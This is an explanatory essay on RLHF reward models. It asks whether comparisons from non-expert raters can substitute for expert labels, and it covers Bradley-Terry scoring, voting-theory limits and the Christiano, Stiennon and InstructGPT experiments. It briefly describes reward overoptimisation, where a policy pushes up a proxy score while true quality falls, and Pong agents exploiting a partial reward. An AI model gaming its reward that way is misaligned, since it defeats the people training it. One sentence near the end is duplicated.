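# Whether learned human preferences can replace expert labels, and how reward models generalise

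## What preference labels and expert labels are, and how a reward model learns

A reward model is a program, usually a slightly modified language model, that takes a question and a candidate answer and returns a single number for how good the answer is. To train it, developers show people two or more answers to the same question and ask which they prefer. The reward model learns to give higher scores to the kind of answer that people pick, and can then score answers that nobody has looked at. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a second model, which writes the answers, to get high scores from the reward model. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to 2017 experiments in which Christiano and colleagues fitted reward predictors to people's comparisons of short stretches of behaviour in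 Atari games and simulated robotics.

Comparisons cost little to collect when almost anyone can make them, while an expert's time is expensive. People therefore hope that comparisons could bring a model up to expert standard even though no expert has supplied an answer for most of the cases it will handle. How reasonable that hope is depends on what information comparisons provide that other kinds of supervision don't, and vice versa.

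### Four sources of supervision

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol syrup to give a 20 kg child for one dose. The doctor prescribed 15 mg per kilogram, and the syrup contains 120 mg in every 5 ml. The child needs 300 mg, which is 12.5 ml of syrup.

A pharmacist could write a good reply, called a demonstration, and the developer could train the model to reproduce it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) points out that this training works one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and teaches the model one specific response, with no example of what to avoid. A demonstration contains a lot of information but is slow to make. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark built from real work in 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals needed an average of 404 minutes per task, worth $361 at median wages.

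The pharmacist could instead read a model's reply and mark it right or wrong. This verdict covers only that reply, but it is based on a fixed standard. Reviewing a model's attempt at a GDPval task took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86, about a quarter of the price of doing the work. Demonstrations and verdicts are both expert labels, because a qualified person supplied an answer or a judgement for that particular case.

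A preference label is thinner. It records which of two or more outputs for the same prompt a rater chose, the rater being whoever made the choice, expert or not. The choice is relative, so a reply of 15 ml will beat a reply of 50 ml although both are wrong; Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often merely better than the alternatives on show. In 2026, by Lambert's estimate, one human preference label costs a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a frontier model asked for the same judgement costs less than a cent. (The rule of thumb he offers is that human labels are noisy with little systematic bias, and machine labels the reverse.)

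Comparisons can be expensive too. Patwardhan and colleagues also had experts rank deliverables side by side, and each comparison took over an hour on average. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) makes the same point about medical assistance, where each label may need expert knowledge and careful judgement. Choosing between responses costs less than writing one, but most of the gap between $86 and $1 comes from asking about shorter material or asking people who are not experts.

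The last source is an automatic check. For the parent's question, a short script could extract the number before "ml" and compare it with 12.5; for code, it could run tests. Researchers call the resulting score a verifiable reward. Once somebody has written the answer key, each check takes almost no effort, and neither fatigue nor persuasive writing affects the result. But these checks are narrow, so a reply that gives 12.5 ml and then advises a dose every hour would pass. Developers can also turn checks into comparisons by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one, so that the script ranks them instead of a rater. When a script can't check the answers, some developers now have a model grade them against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt.

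### The RLHF procedure

RLHF normally starts from a model that can already answer questions passably because it was trained on demonstrations. This model, which produces the outputs and is changed by training, is called the policy in reinforcement learning.

The developers take a prompt and sample at least two outputs from the policy. For the parent's question, output A might give 12.5 ml with only two lines of arithmetic. Output B might open with kind words about the child, explain how to use the measuring syringe, and give 15 ml.

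A rater then compares them. Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or, as in Anthropic's early work, on an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Training usually uses only which output won, so most of this detail is discarded. Meta tried to keep it in Llama 2 by requiring a wider score gap for strongly preferred answers, but dropped this in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Ranking several outputs at once produces more pairs for the effort, since four ranked outputs yield six comparisons. When several raters see the same pair, someone has to merge their answers, for instance by majority vote. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) counts this merging as a separate step in the procedure.

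To build a reward model, developers usually take a copy of the policy and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into one number, the score. They then train the whole model on the comparisons so that chosen outputs tend to score higher than rejected ones. They normally make only one pass over the data, because the model may memorise the pairs if it sees them again.

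Now the reward model can go to work on the policy. The policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the course that accompanies his book, gives the objective as

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, π is the policy being trained and π₀ the model it started from. The KL term measures how far the two models' probabilities for the same text have drifted apart, and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the score is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that chases it too hard runs into overoptimisation, where the score keeps climbing while true quality stalls or falls.

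Best-of-n is a cheaper alternative that leaves the policy unchanged. The developer samples n outputs and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Patwardhan and colleagues used a similar method, but they prompted GPT-5 to pick the best of four submissions instead of using a separately trained reward model. Other methods, of which direct preference optimisation is the best known, train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. They use the same data and raise most of the same questions about it.

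### The Bradley-Terry formula, worked through

To get from choices to scores, the developer needs an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one item to another is its share of their combined strength. If the strengths stand at three to one, the stronger item wins three times in four. Neural networks produce unrestricted numbers more naturally than positive ones, so the reward model outputs the logarithm of the strength, and the formula becomes

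P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Suppose the reward model gives output A a score of 2.0 and output B a score of 1.0. Then exp(2.0) is 7.39 and exp(1.0) is 2.72, and 7.39 divided by their sum of 10.11 is 0.73. The scores therefore correspond to a 73% predicted chance that a rater will choose A.

Training needs a measure of how wrong that prediction was. The loss for one comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the rater did:

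loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

If the rater chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater chose B, to which the model had given a probability of only 0.27, the loss is 1.31. Training then adjusts the scores, widening the gap with a weight of 0.27 if the rater chose A, or narrowing it with a weight of 0.73 if the rater chose B. If 73 raters out of a hundred choose A and 27 choose B, these adjustments cancel out and the gap stays at 1.0. The gap therefore reflects how reliably raters would choose one answer over the other, which need not match how much better that answer is.

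Adding 10 to both scores makes them 12.0 and 11.0, but their difference is still 1.0, so the probability is still 0.73 and both possible losses are unchanged. The same is true for any constant, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning alone. A Bradley-Terry score doesn't include a threshold, unlike the pharmacist's verdict, which places a reply above or below one. This is one of several limits on what can be learned from orderings alone. Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation".

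### How a few thousand comparisons stand in for labels on every case

A reward model saves expert labour mainly because, once fitted, it can score answers that raters never saw. Suppose a developer buys 5,000 comparisons at $1 to $10 each, for a total of $5,000 to $50,000. Reinforcement learning then runs on 50,000 prompts, within the range of 10,000 to 100,000 that Lambert gives as an example budget for that stage, and samples eight answers to each. The policy generates these 400,000 answers during training, so they are all new and need scoring. No team of pharmacists could score them fast enough, but the reward model can score them all for the cost of running it.

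A reward model can do this because it is built on a language model that has already learned, from its earlier training, to distinguish texts in many ways, such as whether a sum is correct, whether a reply addresses the question, and how polite it is. The comparisons mostly have to establish which of these distinctions raters care about and how much. Five thousand examples might be enough for that, but would be far too few to teach pharmacology from scratch.

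How few comparisons a reward model needs is an open question. *GFRIEND* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on a small amount of preference data, expanded by augmentation, performed comparably to models trained on large datasets. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* instead selects which comparisons to request, and reports better reward-model accuracy and best-of-n results than existing selection methods. Both results concern training an equally good reward model with less preference data, and neither shows that the reward model matches an expert. Large projects still buy preference data in bulk. Lambert describes a contract of roughly $500,000, delivered in weekly batches over about six weeks, as small.

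This leaves two questions that are easy to confuse. The first, substitution, is whether the learned signal can bring a model to expert quality on the sort of case that raters compared, without an expert's answer for every case. The second, generalisation, is whether the signal still holds when the cases change. Success at either does not guarantee the other. A reward model might rank replies about paracetamol as a pharmacist would, but rank replies about insulin badly. Another might learn only that raters like a friendly opening, and apply that preference across every subject in medicine. It would generalise, but it could not replace a pharmacist's judgement.

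A difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is used on goes by the name of distribution shift. Five kinds come up again and again in the evidence:

- New prompts, of the same general sort. The next child weighs 14 kg and the syrup is a different strength.
- New kinds of output. As the policy trains, its replies may grow longer, or sprout tables and warnings, until they look like nothing the raters compared. RLHF brings this shift on itself, and it is why Lambert advises collecting comparisons on outputs from the model in training, or a close relative, and repeating the exercise as the model changes.
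- New domains: from doses to tenancy law, or to computer code.
- Harder tasks. The child has failing kidneys and takes four other medicines, and the raters only ever compared replies to questions they could work out for themselves.
- People with other preferences. The raters were paid contractors and the users are anxious parents. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists as an open question whether labels made in a workplace carry over to end users at all.

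### A report of taste, or evidence of what is correct

Suppose the rater comparing the two replies about the syrup picks B, the kind one with the wrong dose. If the developer wanted to find out which reply people like, that label is not a mistake and a pharmacist has no grounds to overrule it, but if the developer wanted to find out how much syrup to give, the label is wrong. The reward model receives the same record in both cases.

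Coyne gives the most careful account of this ambiguity, separating three roles that a rater's judgement can play. In the first, the rater extends the designers' judgement to cases they have no time for, and the designers may overrule any label they disagree with. In the second, the rater has authority as part of a representative sample of the public, and the rater's choice settles the matter without having to match any independent standard. In the third, the rater supplies evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. Coyne's example of a factual question is whether a model got a medication dosage right. He considers whether the model should sound excited or neutral a matter of style with no correct answer.

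Published projects differ in the role they give raters, and seldom state it. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the standard recipe, to their own preferences, and they marked down prospective raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Coyne classes this as extension. Anthropic's researchers, in work from the same year, let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, which Coyne reads as a search for evidence.

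For the substitution question most of this reduces to one line. A label can report what somebody likes, whether that somebody is the rater, the designers or the public. Or it can serve as evidence of what is correct. Only in the second use does it compete with an expert label, since only there are the rater and the pharmacist answering the same question. (Extension can fall on either side. If what the designers want is the correct dose, a rater standing in for them is after the correct dose too.)

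When labels record tastes, the raters should resemble the people whose tastes matter, and any disagreement among them is the finding. Raters who supply evidence about a fact should know something about the subject, and if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Combining their labels can help, as Condorcet's jury theorem explains. If three independent raters each identify the better dose 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, because the kind reply misleads them, the majority is right 35% of the time, and adding more such raters lowers that figure further.

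In practice, a single click usually mixes the two. Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when deciding which of two poems is better. But raters also compare answers to factual questions, under instructions such as InstructGPT's, which asked for outputs that were at once helpful, truthful and harmless. GDPval's expert graders, too, often weighed style and layout along with correctness. Coyne proposes that developers collect a separate label for each quality, with raters and instructions suited to it, but concedes that someone must still decide how to weigh the results against one another. The proposal seems right for an answer about a dose, where the pharmacist could judge the number and the parents could judge the manner.

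Most existing preference data do not cleanly separate accuracy from writing quality. In Lambert's example, one reply explains the blue sky by Rayleigh scattering, and the other by light and the atmosphere "and stuff". The first is both better informed and better written, so a rater who knows no physics could choose it for its style alone. A reward model trained on such pairs would predict new pairs of the same kind equally well whether it had learned to favour the physics or the prose. To tell which it had learned, an experiment needs cases in which the well-written answer is wrong. It also needs a gold label, the answer that experimenters treat as correct when scoring the results, from a source other than the raters' choices.

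## What comparisons can and cannot reveal in theory

Two arguments support the hope that comparisons can replace expert labels. The first is that judging an answer is often easier than producing it, so a rater who could not have written the expert's answer might still recognise it. The second is that the mistakes of many raters cancel out. Each argument holds only under conditions that theorists have spelled out.

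### Judging is often easier than producing

A finished sudoku takes a minute to check and perhaps half an hour to solve. Computer scientists call this difference a generation-verification gap. It is an obvious reason to have people judge answers rather than write them, but a less obvious reason to use a reward model, because the model must learn to judge from the same comparisons that could have trained the policy directly.

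In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examine why RLHF usually outperforms direct preference optimisation (DPO) in practice. Unlike DPO, RLHF trains a reward model before it trains the policy. The reward model adds no information, since its scores all derive from the same comparisons that DPO uses. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods produce the same policy under idealised conditions, the main one being that the reward models and the policies can express the same set of scoring rules. Yet in their summarisation tests, which used the same data, starting model and optimiser for both methods, RLHF won by 10 to 12 percentage points, with GPT-4o as the judge.

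They illustrate their explanation with a maze in a footnote. To judge a route, a model needs two rules, that the route must reach the exit and that it must not go through a wall. To produce a route, it needs the correct turn at every junction. A modest number of comparisons could establish the two rules but not all the turns. Once the reward model has the rules, reinforcement learning can find the turns by trial and error, which uses computation instead of labels.

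Formally, the learner finds a simple reward that fits the comparisons, which restricts it to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. If the reinforcement-learning step works perfectly, the result is the policy in that smaller set that best fits the comparisons. Searching a smaller set takes less data. With unlimited comparisons this advantage should vanish, because the data would determine the right action in every situation anyway.

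The advantage should also disappear wherever judging is no easier than producing, and Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first cut the summaries to two words, which made writing one hardly more complicated than judging one, and the advantage shrank to about one percentage point at best. They then scored summaries with ROUGE-L, a metric that roughly counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary written by a person. Judging a summary this way requires the reference, and anyone who has the reference can produce a top-scoring summary by copying it. The advantage disappeared in this test. These results come from one task and one family of models, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against its rivals.

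The ROUGE-L result matters for expert labels because many factual questions raise the same problem. To check the dose of syrup, a rater has to do the pharmacist's whole calculation, and a rater who can't do it can judge only the tone of the reply. The argument therefore supports replacing expert labels with preferences for only some tasks. The theorem also assumes that the labels reflect the right standard. Experiments with people are needed to test whether they can judge what they can't produce.

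### Averaging removes independent error

If the earlier jury example had five independent raters instead of three, each still right 70% of the time, the majority would be right 84% of the time. This is the sum of the chances that exactly three (31%), exactly four (36%) or all five (17%) are right. With 25 such raters, the majority would be right 98% of the time.

Preference datasets rarely contain five votes on each pair, let alone 25. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2020) shows that averaging can work without repeated votes on the same pair. In its model, an experimenter watches one person choose from randomly drawn pairs of options, almost never the same pair twice. On each pair the person may err, but is more likely than not to pick the option they truly prefer. The experimenter adopts the ordering that contradicts the fewest recorded choices.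 As choices accumulate, this estimate converges on the true ordering, even if the experimenter doesn't know how often the person errs or on which pairs. The pairs must cover the whole range of alternatives, and the candidate orderings must be restricted enough that the estimate doesn't just fit the noise. A reward model is a different estimator, but it relies on the same effect when it pools single labels on thousands of different pairs.

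The crucial condition is that the person is right more often than wrong *on every pair*. We can model a rater's impression of how much better reply A is than reply B as the sum of three parts: the true difference, a bias that all raters share, and an individual error. Averaging a hundred raters' impressions shrinks the individual errors to about a tenth of their usual size but leaves the shared bias unchanged. If the worse reply is kinder, and raters' bias towards kindness exceeds the true difference in quality, the average favours the worse reply, and adding raters makes that wrong verdict look more certain.

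An accuracy figure alone doesn't show whether raters' errors are independent or shared. If raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote of five is right 84% of the time. If they are all right on the same 70% of pairs and all wrong on the rest, the majority vote stays at 70% however many raters are added. Checking whether the raters agree doesn't help, because two who err independently agree on only 58% of pairs, while two who make the same errors agree on all of them. The dataset with shared errors therefore looks better until someone compares it with gold labels from another source.

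### Three strategies and an election

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that training on comparisons can fall far short of the best available policy, even if the raters are perfect, the supply of labels is unlimited, and the developer can request a comparison of any two outputs at any time.

They picture a language model as a set of answering strategies learned in its first round of training, plus a mechanism that selects which one to use for a query. Later training changes only that mechanism. They cite findings that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well, and that models already have reasoning behaviours before reinforcement learning. The mechanism can't treat every query individually, so it selects the same strategy for queries that the model represents similarly.

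Training therefore resembles an election in which each query is a voter, the strategies are the candidates, and each ballot ranks the strategies by how well they would answer that query. The comparison holds even when people don't disagree, since a single rater with flawless judgement would fill in all the ballots.

Suppose three parents ask about paracetamol in nearly the same words, but the third parent's child has a kidney disease that the message doesn't mention. Strategy A is to calculate the dose and give it. Strategy B is to give no dose and send the parent to a pharmacist. Strategy C is to give the dose and add a sentence about illnesses that would make it unsafe, which slightly clutters the reply. The values below are illustrative and fit an algebraic example from Zhao and colleagues.

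| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total value | Ranking points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dose only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B: no dose, see a pharmacist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C: dose with a warning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

The model can't distinguish the three messages, so it must use one strategy for all of them. C is clearly the best. But according to an earlier result that Zhao and colleagues build on, standard RLHF chooses as a Borda count would. In a Borda count, each voter gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its last. A gets 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 points, C gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and B gets 0 + 0 + 2 = 2, so A wins.

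A different voting rule wouldn't solve the problem. A also beats C head to head on two of the three queries. If C were worth only 0.1 on each query instead of 0.9, all three ballots would stay the same, even though A would be worth almost seven times as much as C. Any algorithm that receives only the ballots has to treat these two situations alike.

### Why robust strategies lose

C loses because it never comes first. It trails A by 0.1 on the routine queries and beats A by 0.9 on the dangerous one, but each result counts as a single win in the data. Like C, strategies that guard against rare failures often do slightly worse on every easy case and much better on a few hard ones.

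Zhao and colleagues argue that reasoning models are a real example. These models often backtrack, meaning they go back over a step and try again, though most of the time the step was fine. They can't reliably detect when backtracking is needed, so they do it freely, and this makes them more robust. In one small test, the researchers inserted the word "not" into the models' working every 100 tokens. An ordinary model's accuracy fell from 40% to 28%, while a version trained on reasoning traces stayed at 56%.

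To see how raters would treat backtracking, Zhao and colleagues collected pairs of correct answers to the same problem, one with backtracking and one direct, and had Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between them in place of a human rater. Under instructions modelled on InstructGPT's, Gemini chose the direct answer 78% of the time on mathematics problems. On a set of mostly logic puzzles, it chose the direct answer 52% of the time and the backtracking answer 41%. When the instructions only asked which answer was better, it chose the direct answer 94% of the time on the mathematics problems and 70% on the puzzles. Length explains only part of this preference, because Gemini still chose the direct answer more often when the researchers compared the shortest answer of each kind.

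This is weaker evidence than the theorem it illustrates. No human rated the answers, and the margin was modest, at 52% to 41%. Both answers in every pair were correct, so the test left out cases where backtracking corrects an answer that would otherwise have been wrong. A real dataset would contain such cases, and backtracking would win them. The test does show that backtracking tends to lose when it wasn't needed, which is what the election model requires of a compromise candidate.

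### The square-root theorem

The general theorem covers every pretrained model and every training algorithm that uses only comparisons. For each combination, there is an objective on which the trained policy is worse than the best achievable policy by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies. The theorem requires many more possible queries than either strategies or internal categories into which the model sorts queries. If the algorithm could observe the values themselves, even with noise, ordinary reinforcement learning would reach the best policy in the limit.

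To illustrate the proof's construction, suppose there are 100 strategies and the model can't tell any of the queries apart. The queries fall into ten equal groups, and each group ranks a different strategy first on its ballots. Any algorithm will use at least one of these ten favourites no more than 10% of the time. Now suppose that, with every ballot unchanged, the choice of strategy matters only for the group with that favourite. Its queries get a value of 1 from their favourite and almost nothing from any other strategy, while all other queries get about 0.01 from any strategy.

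Always using the neglected favourite would earn an average of about 0.109 per query, nearly six times as much as the trained policy, which earns at most about 0.019. With 10,000 strategies and a hundred groups, the factor is about fifty.

### Asking how much better

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, reach a related conclusion with a much shorter proof. They prove that no algorithm that uses only ordinal comparisons (records of which output is better, but not by how much) can always select the model the developer would most prefer.

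Suppose two models differ on only two prompts. The first model avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and the second writes more gracefully on the other. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but one cares more about medicine and the other about style, so they want different models. Because their comparisons are identical, the algorithm gives them both the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them. Unlike the square-root theorem, this result doesn't quantify the loss.

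Such trade-offs do arise in training. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through an ordinary DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the average improved. A record of which responses won doesn't show which prompts matter, so it can't be used to decide which ones should get worse.

Their remedy is cardinal feedback, meaning a number for how much better one output is. A score out of five won't do, since nothing guarantees that a 5 is worth five times as much as a 1. They borrow a method from economics and ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. If a rater names a sum w, the reward model learns to put a gap of that size between the two scores, by minimising

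loss = [r(better) − r(worse) − w]²

They prove that training will select the preferred model if it has enough honest answers of this sort. The proof assumes that money measures value on the same scale throughout. Five raters gave more than 25,000 such judgements, and reported that each took 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. No money changed hands, so the sums are what the raters said they would pay.

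Choices alone can reveal strength of preference if the options include gambles, as Chambers and colleagues show for the standard theory of choice under risk. On the first paracetamol query, a rater could choose between C for certain and a gamble that yields A with some probability and B otherwise. The rater will switch to the gamble once A's probability passes 90%, and that switching point gives C's value, 0.9. But gambles on one prompt set the scale for that prompt only. Whitfill and Slocum's two developers could agree about every such gamble and still disagree about which prompt matters more.

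A little cardinal data may be enough to limit the loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a result in voting theory that the loss stays below a fixed factor if the algorithm can request cardinal ratings, and the number it needs grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. They suggest that raters could flag especially bad responses. A pharmacist's judgement that a reply is dangerous would be one such flag. Experts might then have a more modest role, supplying a few absolute judgements to calibrate many cheap comparisons.

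### Whether noisy choices already reveal strength

Developers may already be able to infer the strength of a preference from comparisons, because raters are less consistent when two outputs are close. If 95% of raters prefer the same answer in one comparison and only 55% do in another, the first preference is presumably stronger. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these percentages into gaps between scores, and earlier theorems show that preference learning can find the best policy when the formula holds.

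Zhao and colleagues reply that it depends on what the strengths in the formula represent. In the usual version, the value of an output is the logarithm of its strength, so a 75% win rate always corresponds to the same difference in value, about 1.1. If the value is instead the strength itself, outputs worth 0.75 and 0.25 produce a 75% win rate, and so do outputs worth 0.003 and 0.001. We can then calculate the ratio of the two values on a query from the win rate, but we can't tell whether the query matters.

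They prove that in this second version the shortfall can grow at least in proportion to the number of strategies, rather than to its square root. The theorem also allows some queries to carry far more value than others, which the stricter form of the square-root result rules out, so the faster growth doesn't show that noise makes things worse. Both versions fit the Bradley-Terry model, and a developer who sees only choices cannot tell which one applies.

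The usual Bradley-Terry model can also lead to poor results when raters differ. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) give each user a separate Bradley-Terry model and study the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average satisfaction under the trained policy. For RLHF and DPO, this ratio can grow exponentially with the parameter that governs how sharply users' choices respond to differences in value, or have no limit, depending on how the developer samples the pairs. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that is preferred at least half the time against any other, keeps the ratio to about half that parameter.

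Whitfill and Slocum add a simpler objection. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Both win rates are close to 100%, so the formula assigns both improvements about the same importance. Whitfill and Slocum also object that most datasets contain only one comparison per pair, which is too few to estimate a win rate. This second objection is less persuasive because a reward model can pool data from similar pairs.

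They also tested the formula on their own data. Raters' stated sums clustered more tightly around the middle than Bradley-Terry implies, and a model trained on those sums predicted unseen sums with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain comparisons. Some of that improvement was inevitable, because only the first model was trained on sums.

The objection also conflicts with the averaging argument. If raters' inconsistency reflects the strength of preference, a developer who collects five votes and keeps only the majority verdict loses that information. Keeping the vote split preserves both the verdict and the information about strength.

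### From the worst case to ordinary tasks

The negative theorems prove that comparisons fail badly on some objective, but not how often a developer will meet such an objective. The construction with 100 strategies chooses the objective after the algorithm is fixed, places nearly all the value in a tenth of the queries, and assumes the model can't recognise those queries. If a model can tell dangerous questions from routine ones, it may use different strategies for the two kinds, which reduces the loss. The theorem also gives no way to count the strategies in a real model, so nobody can calculate the factor for a particular system.

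For tasks with right and wrong answers, the problem can disappear. If every answer is worth either 1 or 0, and raters record a tie when two answers are both right or both wrong, each comparison gives the exact difference in value. Ranking strategies by wins minus losses then ranks them by how many answers they get right. Zhao and colleagues suggest a similar rule as a partial fix, in which raters declare a tie unless one response is significantly better.

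The fix works on the paracetamol example. A and C now tie on the first two queries, and B and C tie on the third. C finishes with three wins and no losses, A with two wins and two losses, and B with one win and four losses. But if the interface forces raters to choose between two correct answers, they will choose on style, and the original problem returns.

Among the studies covered here, only Whitfill and Slocum measure how much the missing information matters with human raters. They took pairs of models that differed on three prompts, asked raters which model they preferred overall, and checked whether training on the raters' prompt-by-prompt feedback favoured the same one. Across 401 cases, plain comparisons led to the preferred model 83% of the time and stated sums 90%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, and in those the stated sums were right 92% of the time and the comparisons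 33%. Because each pair differed on only three prompts, the experiment could barely reproduce the situation that the square-root theorem relies on, in which a rare but critical query is outnumbered by many routine ones.

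## Experiments that train on preferences instead of demonstrations or true rewards

To find out how much a policy loses on ordinary tasks by learning from comparisons, experimenters can train a second policy on different or richer information and see which does better. Three experiments of this kind, from 2017, 2020 and 2022, established RLHF. They measured success against a simulator's own reward, summaries by Reddit users, and other language models, respectively, and none used an expert's answers.

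### Robots and Atari games

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without showing them the true reward. For most tasks, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description, then watched pairs of video clips, each lasting a second or two. They picked the better clip, called a tie, or said they couldn't compare them. A typical choice took three to five seconds. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward model to these choices, summing its predicted rewards over each clip, and at the same time trained the agent on those predictions.

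The agents started as untrained networks, without the knowledge that a language model brings to RLHF. Christiano and colleagues also removed clues about the goal from the simulators. An episode normally ends when a robot falls over, and an agent might learn from this that falling is bad, so they let the episodes continue. The comparisons were then the agents' only information about the goal.

The yardstick was ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, which the simulator calculates at every step. With 700 comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched it on all eight robotics tasks. Results on the Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, it beat the agent trained on the score. An agent seldom overtakes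 another car by chance, so the score gives it little to learn from, whereas raters favoured any progress towards overtaking. (Another standard algorithm did about as well from the score alone.)

Where these agents did "better", they did better than agents trained on the true reward. Nobody compared them with human players. The experiment is still the cleanest test of substitution described here, because the final scores came from the simulator, not from raters. But the tasks were easy to judge, since anyone can see that a robot has fallen over without knowing how to move its joints. Each result with human raters comes from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the comparisons for two of the robotics tasks.

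The method also worked where no score existed. The researchers taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. However, when simulated raters made all their comparisons at the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies. Their reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips. RLHF itself causes this shift to new kinds of output, because the agent's behaviour changes as it trains.

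### Summaries of Reddit posts

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used human comparisons to train language models, because summaries have no built-in score. The researchers first trained the models on about 123,000 Reddit posts to imitate the short summaries the posters had written. Paid raters then made 64,832 comparisons between summaries from various sources. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used reinforcement learning to train the language models to write summaries it scored highly.

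Raters compared each model's summaries with the posters' own. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time for a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, but only 43% of the time for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate the posters. For a preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, the rate was still about 65% after a correction for its longer summaries, which lowered it by about five points.

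"Better than human" here means better than the line or two a Reddit user wrote to summarise their own post. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships. One man asked for tips before a first date at the beach and wrote that he was nervous and excited. In his own summary he wrote "terrified", while the model wrote that he was a bit nervous and excited. Raters judged how faithfully a summary conveyed the post to someone who would never read it, which posters may not have been trying to do. Raters gave the top mark, seven out of seven, to 23% of the posters' summaries and 45% of the preference-trained model's.

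The test against imitation is also uneven. Unpaid Reddit users wrote the demonstrations, whereas the comparisons came from raters whom the researchers trained and monitored over thousands of hours, answering their questions in a shared chat room. For a fair test, the researchers would have had to pay the same raters to spend as many hours writing good summaries. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say it would have cost too much. Their result therefore can't show how much of the advantage came from using comparisons instead of demonstrations and how much came from using careful raters instead of casual writers.

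The results did give some support to the averaging argument. A single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common answer of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

The 6.7-billion-parameter model then summarised CNN and Daily Mail articles, although its summarisation training had contained only Reddit posts. Raters scored its summaries almost as highly as those of a model trained on the news sites' own reference summaries, which were about twice as long. The references were a weak standard, because raters preferred the first three sentences of the article, scoring them 6.23 out of seven against 5.54 for the reference. In 20 cases where the reference had lost badly, the researchers found that 13 references left out a key point, often because the writer assumed that the reader had seen the headline,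 and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. The evidence for transfer is stronger, because the model that had only imitated Reddit summaries did clearly worse on the same articles.

### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from one task to the many kinds of request that OpenAI's customers typed. About 40 contractors supplied demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts and ranked between four and nine outputs for each of the 33,000 prompts in a second dataset. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

 
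Reinforcement learning then ran on 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all.

Raters compared InstructGPT only with other models, not with answers written by people. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The most useful comparison is with a model of the same size trained only on the demonstrations, which InstructGPT beat 73% of the time. Because InstructGPT had also learned from those demonstrations, this result shows that adding preferences to demonstrations helps, but not that preferences can replace them.

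Ouyang and colleagues also tested distribution shift in two ways. First, they hired raters who had supplied no training data and hadn't taken the screening test. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as strongly as the original raters did. Second, they trained reward models on four groups of raters and tested them on a fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Accuracy fell only slightly, but the shift was also small, because the new raters came from the same hiring platforms and did the same paid job.

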